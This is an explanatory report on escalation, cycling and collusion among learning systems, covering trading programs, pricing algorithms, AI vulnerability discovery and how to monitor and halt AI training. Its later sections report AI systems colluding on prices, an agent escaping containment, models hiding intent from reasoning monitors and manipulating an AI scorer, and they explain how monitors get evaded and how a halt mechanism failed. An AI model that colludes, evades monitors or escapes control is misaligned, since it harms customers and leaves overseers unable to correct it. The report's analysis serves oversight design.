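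The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* criticized the report for offering impressive graphs but few convincing explanations, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the account of high-frequency programs passing contracts around. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

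Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When their programs detect that a price is about to fall, these traders sell to the last buyers at the old price, which makes the price fall a few milliseconds sooner. Slower traders who usually stand ready to buy lose a little money each time. If they respond by buying less, there is too little buying to absorb a large sale. The researchers could not measure the slower traders' losses directly because the regulator closed academic access to the data after their first results.

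Many of the programs reacted to one another without learning. The fund's program followed a fixed rule, and slides for *The Flash Crash* report that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May as they had on the previous three days. The programs' owners had improved them over years of competition, but the crash happened when existing rules operated in unusual conditions. The crash is therefore evidence that interacting programs can disrupt a shared environment, not that learning ran out of control.

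### Price spikes that last less than a second

Smaller versions of the crash were common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds in market data from 2006 to 2011. In each, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. The pattern of these events changed abruptly at durations below about one second, which is too short for people to react.

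The researchers attribute this to crowding. A program that must act within milliseconds can use little information, so it has fewer strategies to choose from. Neil Johnson explains in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013) that programs are then more likely to adopt the same behaviour and form a "cyber mob".

Suppose 1,000 programs each buy or sell one share at random. The numbers of buyers and sellers typically differ by about 32. If the programs share only ten strategies, with 100 programs following each, the typical difference is about 316. The larger imbalance moves the price further, even though the number of programs is the same.

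This would be a collapse of variety that leads to brief market breakdowns. But Johnson and colleagues inferred the crowding from prices and a mathematical model, without seeing what the programs were doing. A single large order could cause a similar spike if few other traders were offering to buy or sell. The data also can't show whether the programs had learned to behave alike or their programmers had the same ideas.

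### Sellers that learn not to compete

Learning is easier to observe in a simulated market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two competing pricing programs could communicate only through their prices. Each program could charge one of 15 prices and remembered what both had charged in the previous period.

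The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each price in each situation. There are 15 × 15 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible responses, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program changes one of them:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ determines how much future profit counts. A program usually chooses the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

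Nearly every pair of sellers settled into stable behavior. Average profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings, on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what the two sellers would earn as a monopoly. The table gives the results for 1,000 runs with one combination of settings.

| Final behaviour | Share of runs | Average position on the profit scale |
|---|---|---|
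| Constant prices | 64% | 86% |
| Prices repeat every two periods | 24% | 85% |
| Prices repeat in a longer cycle | 12% | 79% |

Some of the two-period cycles may occur because the programs' target price falls between two of the 15 available prices. The longer cycles are probably failures to coordinate, since they coincided with lower profits and almost never formed an equilibrium.

High prices lasted because the programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one lowered its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. In an invented example, each program earns 10 per period at high prices. One that undercuts the other earns 15 once, then 4 in each of three periods of punishment, before prices recover. Over those four periods, keeping the high price is worth more than undercutting if the discount factor δ is 0.95 (37.1 against 25.8), but less if δ is 0.35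 (15.2 against 17.1).

As this logic predicts, simulated profits fell from over 80% to 16% on the profit scale when δ was lowered to 0.35, and much of that 16% could be due to rounding to the available prices. At still lower values of δ, profits rose slightly again, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that changing δ also disrupted the learning.

Customers would see this outcome as a mediocre stable state, but the sellers profit from it. Sellers also kept prices high when their costs differed and when three or four of them competed, although the effect weakened as more competitors joined.

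### From simulations to petrol stations

The strongest practical objection is how long the learning took. With mid-range settings, a pair of programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, including 100,000 in which neither strategy changed. That is about 97 years at one price change per hour, or 19 months at one per minute. Calvano and colleagues chose slow learners, however, and prices began to rise long before the programs settled. A company could also train its program in a simulation first, but the program would have to compete against rivals it had never trained with.

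In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations use it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in stations' behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals.

Stations that appeared to adopt the software raised their margins by 9% on average, but only if they had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without rivals, so this pattern suggests that competition weakened. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, which is consistent with gradual learning. But the researchers did not see the software, so they could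 not check whether it had learned to punish price cuts or was following rules that someone had written.

Language models shorten the learning time because their training data already includes material about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language-model agents into a simulated market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and small changes in the instructions changed prices a lot. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that agents selling in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message each other, and that some models colluded more than others.

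These agents adapt within a conversation, while the underlying model stays the same. Two sellers that use the same model may also choose similar prices without having learned anything from each other. Real sellers face changing costs, new competitors and customers who remember being overcharged, but the simulations mostly leave these out. The petrol-station study avoids these simplifications, but it covers older software.

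### More flaws than repairs

In software security, attackers and defenders both look for flaws that would let someone break into a program. Researchers record publicly known flaws under "CVE" numbers. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws.

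Attacks have also increased, but estimates differ on how much. Hinton (2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, and Greig (2026) reports Google's figures in *Google*.

| Who counted | Published flaws | Flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Over 100,000 by mid-November | A steady share of about 1.4% |
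| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Additions to a US government list up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, 127 in all of 2025 |

If the number of flaws doubles and the exploited share stays at 1.4%, attackers exploit twice as many flaws. Cisco's figures instead imply that the share fell by about a third. Neither trend is certain, because the lists use different criteria and attackers may later exploit more of this year's flaws.

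Repairs can help attackers too. Someone who compares a program before and after an update can work out which flaw the update fixed, then attack users who have not installed it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI for this more than for finding new flaws.

The best public record of repairs comes from Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find software flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public record.

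| Anthropic's record | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries published in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Another 4,866 flaws in the November ledger had reached maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But the ledger understates repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, about one in eight of those reported. It adds that VulnCheck sells data on flaws, and that the public record omits repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products.

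Outside reviewers checked 6,376 of the possible flaws, only 17% of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those, though Anthropic counts duplicates as valid. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Results from one project can't be generalized to all 680 that received reports, but they show how much checking can fall to maintainers.

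### Why a backlog is not disengagement

A repair backlog can build up while learning continues, whereas disengagement stops learning. Each review still shows whether the model was right, and each repair removes a weakness, but people don't have enough time to do them all. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck and reports that language models' scores on a test of finding flaws rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

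Suppose maintainers receive 100 valid reports a week and fix the bugs in 60 of them. After a year, 2,080 reports are waiting, and a new one waits about 35 weeks if the maintainers handle them in order. Hiring more people would shrink the backlog, but it would not restart learning between two disengaged populations.

Choosing what to repair first would also help. If attackers will exploit 1.4% of the waiting flaws, maintainers could repair those flaws, about 29 in total, in half a week if they knew which ones they were. Claude's own severity ratings are a poor guide. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two.

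A backlog can still weaken the learning signal. Nobody has checked most of Anthropic's candidates, so, like unlabelled payments at a bank, they can't show where the model goes wrong. Other searchers may also find the same flaws during the wait. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will give maintainers less time from 2027 because this risk is growing. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act, but if the wait in the queue is longer than the deadline, attackers may read about a flaw before anyone has repaired it.

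Capacity is less of a problem when the organisation that finds flaws can also repair them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes repairs to the company's own systems, though an internal "issue" may be much smaller than a published flaw. Cisco's researchers expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would let maintainers catch up, unless new code adds flaws just as quickly.

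### Speed, payoffs and coupling

| | Trading programs in 2010 | Learning price-setters | Searches for software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Milliseconds to minutes | About a year at petrol stations | Days to months |
| Payoffs | Mostly one trader's gain against another's loss, but all depend on a working market | Both sellers gain from high prices and customers pay | Attackers gain at users' expense, while maintainers do the repairs |
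| Coupling | Direct reactions, often by fixed rules | Each learns directly from the other's prices | Loose, through reports, updates and attacks |

Speed limited what people could do during the flash crash, but it doesn't explain why the price-setters settled on high prices. They could do so because high prices benefit both of them and each can quickly punish a price cut. A spammer and a filter have no similar arrangement, because every spam message that gets through is a gain for the spammer and a loss for the filter. Faster price changes could even help sellers keep prices high, because a seller that undercut its rival would profit for less time before the rival retaliated.

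In software security, speed matters most between a flaw's discovery and its repair. Most unrepaired flaws do little harm as long as attackers exploit only a small share of them. If AI made it much easier to turn a published flaw into a working attack, the same number of unrepaired flaws would be more dangerous.

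## What to monitor and where to intervene

To tell whether a contest is escalating or cycling, evaluators have to save old versions of both sides, play them against each other, and bring in opponents from outside the contest. An attack success rate against current opponents isn't enough to distinguish the two, and neither is a spam filter's catch rate.

### A test set in three parts

A practical test set starts with an archive of opponents the defender has already faced, which its owner can keep. Where possible, the owner should save the program that produced the attacks as well as the attacks, since KataGo's defences stopped the original adversary but not new ones trained in the same way. The owner should also save every version of the defender and the program that judges the results. If the judge changes, the measured success rate can change even when the attacker and defender stay the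 same.

Testing a defender only against archived attacks can make it look far too strong. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks from a 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, none worked, although the automatic judge wrongly counted one as a success. Some of GPT-Red's new attacks did succeed in the same scenarios, and the attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training succeeded more often.

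The test set therefore also needs opponents that developed independently, like the robots from separate runs in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. For a deployed system, these opponents could come from other companies, human testers or separate training runs, and an outside testing company or a government institute could keep them. Random opponents are easier to generate and always new, but they never get stronger, so testing against them can't show whether a defender would stop a good attack.

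How the outside opponents learn also matters. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, points out that many results about groups of learners make the unrealistic assumption that all of them learn in much the same way. A human tester, a search program and a trained language model are likely to find different weaknesses.

The remaining part is a private reserve, which nobody uses to train the defender or to choose between versions. For example, the attacks that OpenAI held back included one collection of tasks from each field, such as web search. Someone outside the training team should hold the reserve, because every use of it reveals information that the team could use to choose between versions. If a team tests 20 equally good versions on 200 attacks each, and a fifth of attacks succeed on average, chance alone will typically make the best-scoring version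 look about 5 percentage points better than it is. Once a team has used the reserve to choose a version, those attacks belong in the archive and the reserve needs new ones.

All three parts need some harmless tasks as well, because a defender can stop every attack by refusing to do anything.

### Four defenders against four sets of attacks

In this invented example, a company saves its defender at the end of each quarter, along with the attacks the defender faced that quarter. After a year, the company runs every saved defender against every set of attacks. The tables show the percentage of attacks that succeed. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how each defender did against the attacks from its own quarter.

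If both sides are progressing, the results might look like this:

| Defender | Q1 attacks | Q2 attacks | Q3 attacks | Q4 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Q2 | 12 | 20 | 34 | 48 |
| Q3 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 33 |
| Q4 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

Each column shows how different defenders do against the same attacks, and each row shows how different attacks do against the same defender. Progress requires the figures to decrease down every column and increase along every row. The diagonal stays at 20%.

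This table covers only opponents that adapted to each other. Suppose the company also runs its four defenders against independent attacks. If the attacks' success rate falls from 40% to 18%, the defender has improved in general, but if it stays at 40%, the defender has only adapted to one set of attackers. The attackers need the same check against an independent defender before anyone can call the contest escalation.

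A cycle can produce the same diagonal:

| Defender | Q1 attacks | Q2 attacks | Q3 attacks | Q4 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 20 | 60 | 21 | 59 |
| Q2 | 61 | 20 | 60 | 21 |
| Q3 | 19 | 61 | 20 | 60 |
| Q4 | 60 | 19 | 61 | 20 |

Here the attackers disguise words in odd quarters and use pictures in even ones. The defender forgets how to stop one trick while learning to stop the other, so the third defender is nearly the same as the first. Results count as cycling when figures rise and fall within a column and a later row matches an earlier one.

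Real cycles are rarely this regular, and irregular ones can look like random drift, so a company should also record which tactics each side used. Cartlidge and Bullock did this by marking each generation in which a population's best player played a particular move more than 66% of the time. A mail provider could mark each week in which pictures made up more than two thirds of spam.

Disengagement looks different:

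| Defender | Q1 attacks | Q2 attacks | Q3 attacks | Q4 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 20 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q3 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The attackers have stopped learning, and their latest attacks are so weak that even the oldest defender blocks them all. So the fall in the success rate on the diagonal, from 20% to 3% and then to zero, doesn't show that the defenders have improved. A column can't help anyone choose between defenders if its attacks all fail or all succeed against every defender. Since the second quarter, the company has been choosing defenders without useful feedback, and the older columns show that they have become worse at stopping attacks that used to fail.

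If the defender had started refusing everything instead, the older columns would have fallen to zero too, and it would have failed the harmless tasks.

Small differences in such tables can be due to chance. With 200 attacks in a set, a true rate of 20% could easily come out as 15% or 25%, so the difference between 19% and 21% is not meaningful, while the difference between 20% and 60% is clear. The work grows slowly, because each quarter the company fills in only one more row and one more column, which after three years means 23 new results a quarter.

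### Earlier signals and their false alarms

A few other measurements can give a warning before a year has passed, though none of them is reliable alone.

One warning sign to monitor is a shrinking spread of results. Suppose ten candidate filters caught between 70% and 90% of a batch of spam last year, and all ten catch 97% or 98% of this year's batch. The new batch is little use for choosing between them. Cartlidge's automatic adjustment of virulence relied on a similar signal in simulation. A shrinking spread is a false alarm when the batch is too easy or the candidates are near-copies of one another. Testing the filters on harder attacks can reveal that the batch was too easy, because the spread then returns.

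Another sign to monitor is a fall in the variety of strategies. One simple measure of variety is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each tactic's share of use. Four equally common tactics give a score of 4. If one tactic makes up 85% of attacks and three others 5% each, the score is about 1.4. Researchers have used this measure when training language models. A low score can be harmless, though. The Core War programs came to behave more alike as they got stronger, and an attacker may use only one tactic because the defender has blocked the rest.

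The time between a move and the reply to it may also shorten as systems escalate, though this is only a proposed warning sign. Shorter reply times matter most when replies start to arrive faster than staff can review them. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards trading programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them. But faster replies don't prove that anyone is improving. In Cartlidge and Bullock's simulation, more mutation or stronger selection generally just made the players cycle faster. A company that starts checking for new attacks daily instead of weekly will also record shorter reply times.

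The last signal is rising effort without any absolute gain. If a provider's spending doubles while its results against independent attacks stay the same, it may be in the kind of race Richardson described. But it may just have more customers to protect, or the gain may come later. In hide-and-seek, about 270 million games passed between the ramp defence and box surfing, and a monitor that expected steady gains would have flagged the contest as stuck. This signal is also untested as a predictor.

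Some changes may happen without any of these signs. Hammond and colleagues describe "phase transitions", in which a small change, such as a new participant or a different amount of random exploration, abruptly alters how a group of learners behaves. Their examples come from simple learning systems, so it isn't known how often this happens among deployed ones.

### Where to intervene

Anyone trying to influence the outcome of a contest can change the opponents, rewards, timing, flow of information or costs, or stop the contest. The evidence is much stronger for some of these measures than for others.

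| Measure | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past and varied opponents | Simulation and laboratory training | Real attackers choose themselves |
| Rewards that keep contests close and discourage refusal | Simulation and laboratory training | Nobody sets a criminal's rewards |
| Limits on the size or frequency of updates | Mathematical models; only proposed as regulation | A slower defender leaves gaps open |
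| Staged release | In use, but only proposed as a brake on cycling | Attackers may not yet have adapted |
| Shared blacklists | Field | Attackers replace listed addresses quickly |
| Shared archives of AI opponents | Only proposed | Rivals keep their opponents secret |
| Incident reports | In voluntary use, with little evidence of their effect | Late or selective reports |
| Higher costs for attackers | Field | Attackers move elsewhere |
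| Pauses in trading | Field, with mixed results | Traders may rush to sell first |
| Halts to training jobs | Field, including one failure | Dependent on detection |

### Opponents and rewards

The choice of opponents has the best experimental support. In simulated evolution, testing against a broad population produced steadier progress than testing against a few current champions, and a language model can produce more varied attacks when it trains against several learning defenders instead of one. Wallace and colleagues also trained only the attacker, which did well against the defender it trained with but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one style of attack. Hammond and colleagues give a possible example outside security, in which a negotiating program that has been exposed to too few tactics becomes overconfident when the stakes are high.

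Laboratory evidence for adjusting rewards is nearly as strong. Moderating virulence kept simulated populations engaged, and awarding points for useful work stopped language models from winning by refusing.

Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent is deciding who pays for a failure. For AI agents, this is still a proposal. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators make organisations responsible for insecure systems of interacting agents, so that they invest enough in security. This might help in payment fraud, where customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers. Hammond and colleagues also describe two legal obstacles. A court may find nobody liable if neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected the harm, and it has to divide the blame when several agents cause the harm together.

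### Slower updates and staged release

For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might limit the size or frequency of learning updates, control whether systems update at the same time, or cap the number of systems that interact. Mathematical models give some support, since smaller steps reduced the outward drift in the spam game, and Richardson's equations settled more easily with fewer opponents.

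Those models slowed both sides, but a real defender who slows down alone may end up worse off. Suppose an attacker needs five days to find a gap in each new version. If the defender updates every week and closes the gap each time, the attacker can exploit a gap for two days out of seven, or 29% of the time. If the defender updates every four weeks, that rises to 23 days out of 28, or 82%.

Hammond and colleagues also mention early work on learning rules that keep some quantity constant, as x² + y² stays constant in the continuous spam game. Such rules can make the learners' movements more predictable and so easier to prepare for, though the learners still cycle. The work hasn't yet shown that the method scales to larger systems.

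Staged release limits the damage from a bad version and also lets developers measure a defender's effect. An email provider could give a new spam filter to a random 5% of its mailboxes. If 2% of spam gets past the old filter and 1.5% past the new one in the same week, changes in spammers' tactics can't explain the difference, because both filters faced the same spammers. The gain may not last after a wider release, since spammers have little reason to study a filter while it protects so few people.

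AI companies also do their internal work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while staff did smaller runs and checked the safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that frontier reinforcement learning runs should continue only if they have structured safety documentation. Full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation, are still an aspiration for the company. These rules give reviewers more time, but they address the danger from a single model more than how two learners affect each other.

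### Sharing opponents and incidents

Spam blacklists show that competitors can share information about attackers, but a shared list achieves little when the attacker can replace what is on it. The Storm botnet's operators, for example, moved to new domains.

Sharing AI opponents is difficult because a company that has trained a strong attacker has good reasons to keep it secret. If shared, the attacker could help criminals and reveal the company's methods to rivals. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder joint testing and suggest that governments help to coordinate it, for example through AI safety institutes.

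An outside body could get round this objection by holding every company's attackers and defenders. It would run the contests and give each company only its own success rates, so no company would see a rival's attacks. Companies already let outside firms test their models against privately collected attacks, but a common pool is only a proposal. The pool would be a valuable target for thieves. If every company trained on it, their defenders might also develop the same blind spots, so at least part of it should be kept out of training. Criminals won't contribute, so investigators would still need trap addresses and test purchases to collect their methods.

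Companies give up less by reporting incidents than by handing over their attackers. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes a voluntary process and was published with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to invest too little in reporting tools, because others get much of the benefit, and think this may justify government support. Reports are also less useful when they arrive late. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government site in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September.

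A model card, the standard description of a model, covers a system that does not change after training. Hammond and colleagues recommend adding "reward reports", which document how a system keeps learning and adapting after its release. Without such a record, an outside tester may not know which version was involved in an incident.

### Making attacks expensive

The intervention with the best field evidence is raising the attacker's costs. Complaints to card companies cut spam shops off from the banks they depended on, and chips made counterfeit cards much harder to use. Neither measure required the defender to predict the attacker's next message or payment.

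These measures targeted something that attackers can't replace quickly. A defender can therefore list everything an attack needs and start with the item that takes longest to replace. The main risk is displacement, as when criminals moved from shops to websites. A measure should count as a success only if total harm falls, including harm through other routes.

Monitoring raises the defender's costs. OpenAI estimates that its system for watching models in training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. The company also reports that strengthening security has caused great expense and delay. A smaller company might drop monitoring when money gets tight, unless its rivals had to pay for it too.

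### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic halts, which they call circuit breakers. American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. Since the flash crash, exchanges also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average.

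A pause gives people time to check whether a price reflects real news and to place buy orders. The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause in the flash crash is encouraging, but it was one event, and we can't know whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

The market-wide rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts may still have helped, because investors had real reasons to sell and might have sold in greater panic without them. But the lower closes suggest that a pause can help more with a temporary shortage of buyers than with bad news.

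A halt can also speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. Traders who expect one may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. The limits were so close together that traders had good reason to rush to sell once trading resumed. But Chinese shares were under pressure anyway, so we can't tell from two days how much of the selling the rule caused.

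Hammond and colleagues propose similar pauses for other adaptive systems in safety-critical areas, triggered when behaviour crosses a set threshold. Attackers who knew the threshold could stay below it. If a bank froze transfers whenever fraud passed 100 cases an hour, a careful gang would stop at 90.

### Stopping a training job

OpenAI has built a halt for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt its job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

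1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of rechecking them each time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it recovers. The system covers all research jobs on frontier models, but OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

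OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from later that month, describes the halt as part of a wider plan covering research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, and that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the work. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total time.

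An automatic shutdown can fail even after a person has responded to an alert. In an incident on 20 September 2026, according to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt, triggered when the person responded, would have ended the run in under 19 minutes instead of about 168.

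Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the contest. It is short compared with a training run that lasts weeks, but long for trading programs that react within milliseconds.

### When a halt helps the attacker

A laboratory can stop both learners at once, which gives neither an advantage. If a company stops only its defender's updates, the attacker can keep improving, as one did against Yang and colleagues' frozen defender. A company that pauses training for safety reasons may therefore need to keep repairing the defenders it has already released.

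Stopping the service blocks attacks but also hurts honest users, which some attackers want. A hypothetical online shop loses £500 an hour to fraud, but would lose £5,000 an hour in sales if it switched off card payments. An attacker who wants to harm the shop could therefore do ten times as much damage per hour by triggering the halt as by stealing. It would be better to stop only the riskiest actions, such as payments to new accounts, and resume them on a schedule that the attacker can't control.

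Hammond and colleagues also suggest returning to an earlier strategy when a system behaves badly. The three invented tables show why a company should test the old version before returning to it. If both sides are progressing, going back from the fourth defender to the third raises the success rate of current attacks from 20% to 33%. In the cycle, the same step raises it from 20% to 60%. In the disengaged contest, going back to the second defender would help, because it stops older attacks better than the latest version does and stops current ones equally well.

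### When the monitor becomes an opponent

A monitor is only an observer as long as its verdicts don't affect what the systems learn. If a training program lowers a model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the monitor becomes another opponent. The model can then improve its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and the training program can't distinguish the two. A fall in alarms, like any other improvement against a current opponent, may therefore show only that the model has adapted to that opponent.

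OpenAI has found evidence of this problem in monitoring that reads a model's written reasoning. The company concluded that the method doesn't stop all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model sometimes tried to manipulate its scorer when told that the scorer was another AI, but never when told that the scorer was human.

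Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward doesn't completely remove the pressure to evade the monitor. If developers discard every version that sets off alarms and continue with the rest, they are selecting for versions that don't, just as a researcher selects parents in simulated evolution. Changing the training after each alarm has a similar but slower effect.

Monitors therefore need their own test set. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current activity, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents serve as an archive, and outside red-teamers could supply independent opponents.

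A laboratory could run a second monitor whose verdicts never influence training or the choice of model versions. Suppose the main monitor flags 5% of a model's actions in January and 1% in June, while the second flags 5% in January and 4% in June. Most of the apparent improvement would then probably come from the model avoiding the main monitor's alarms. If both rates fell to 1%, the model might really be behaving better, unless the two monitors are so similar that avoiding one means avoiding both.
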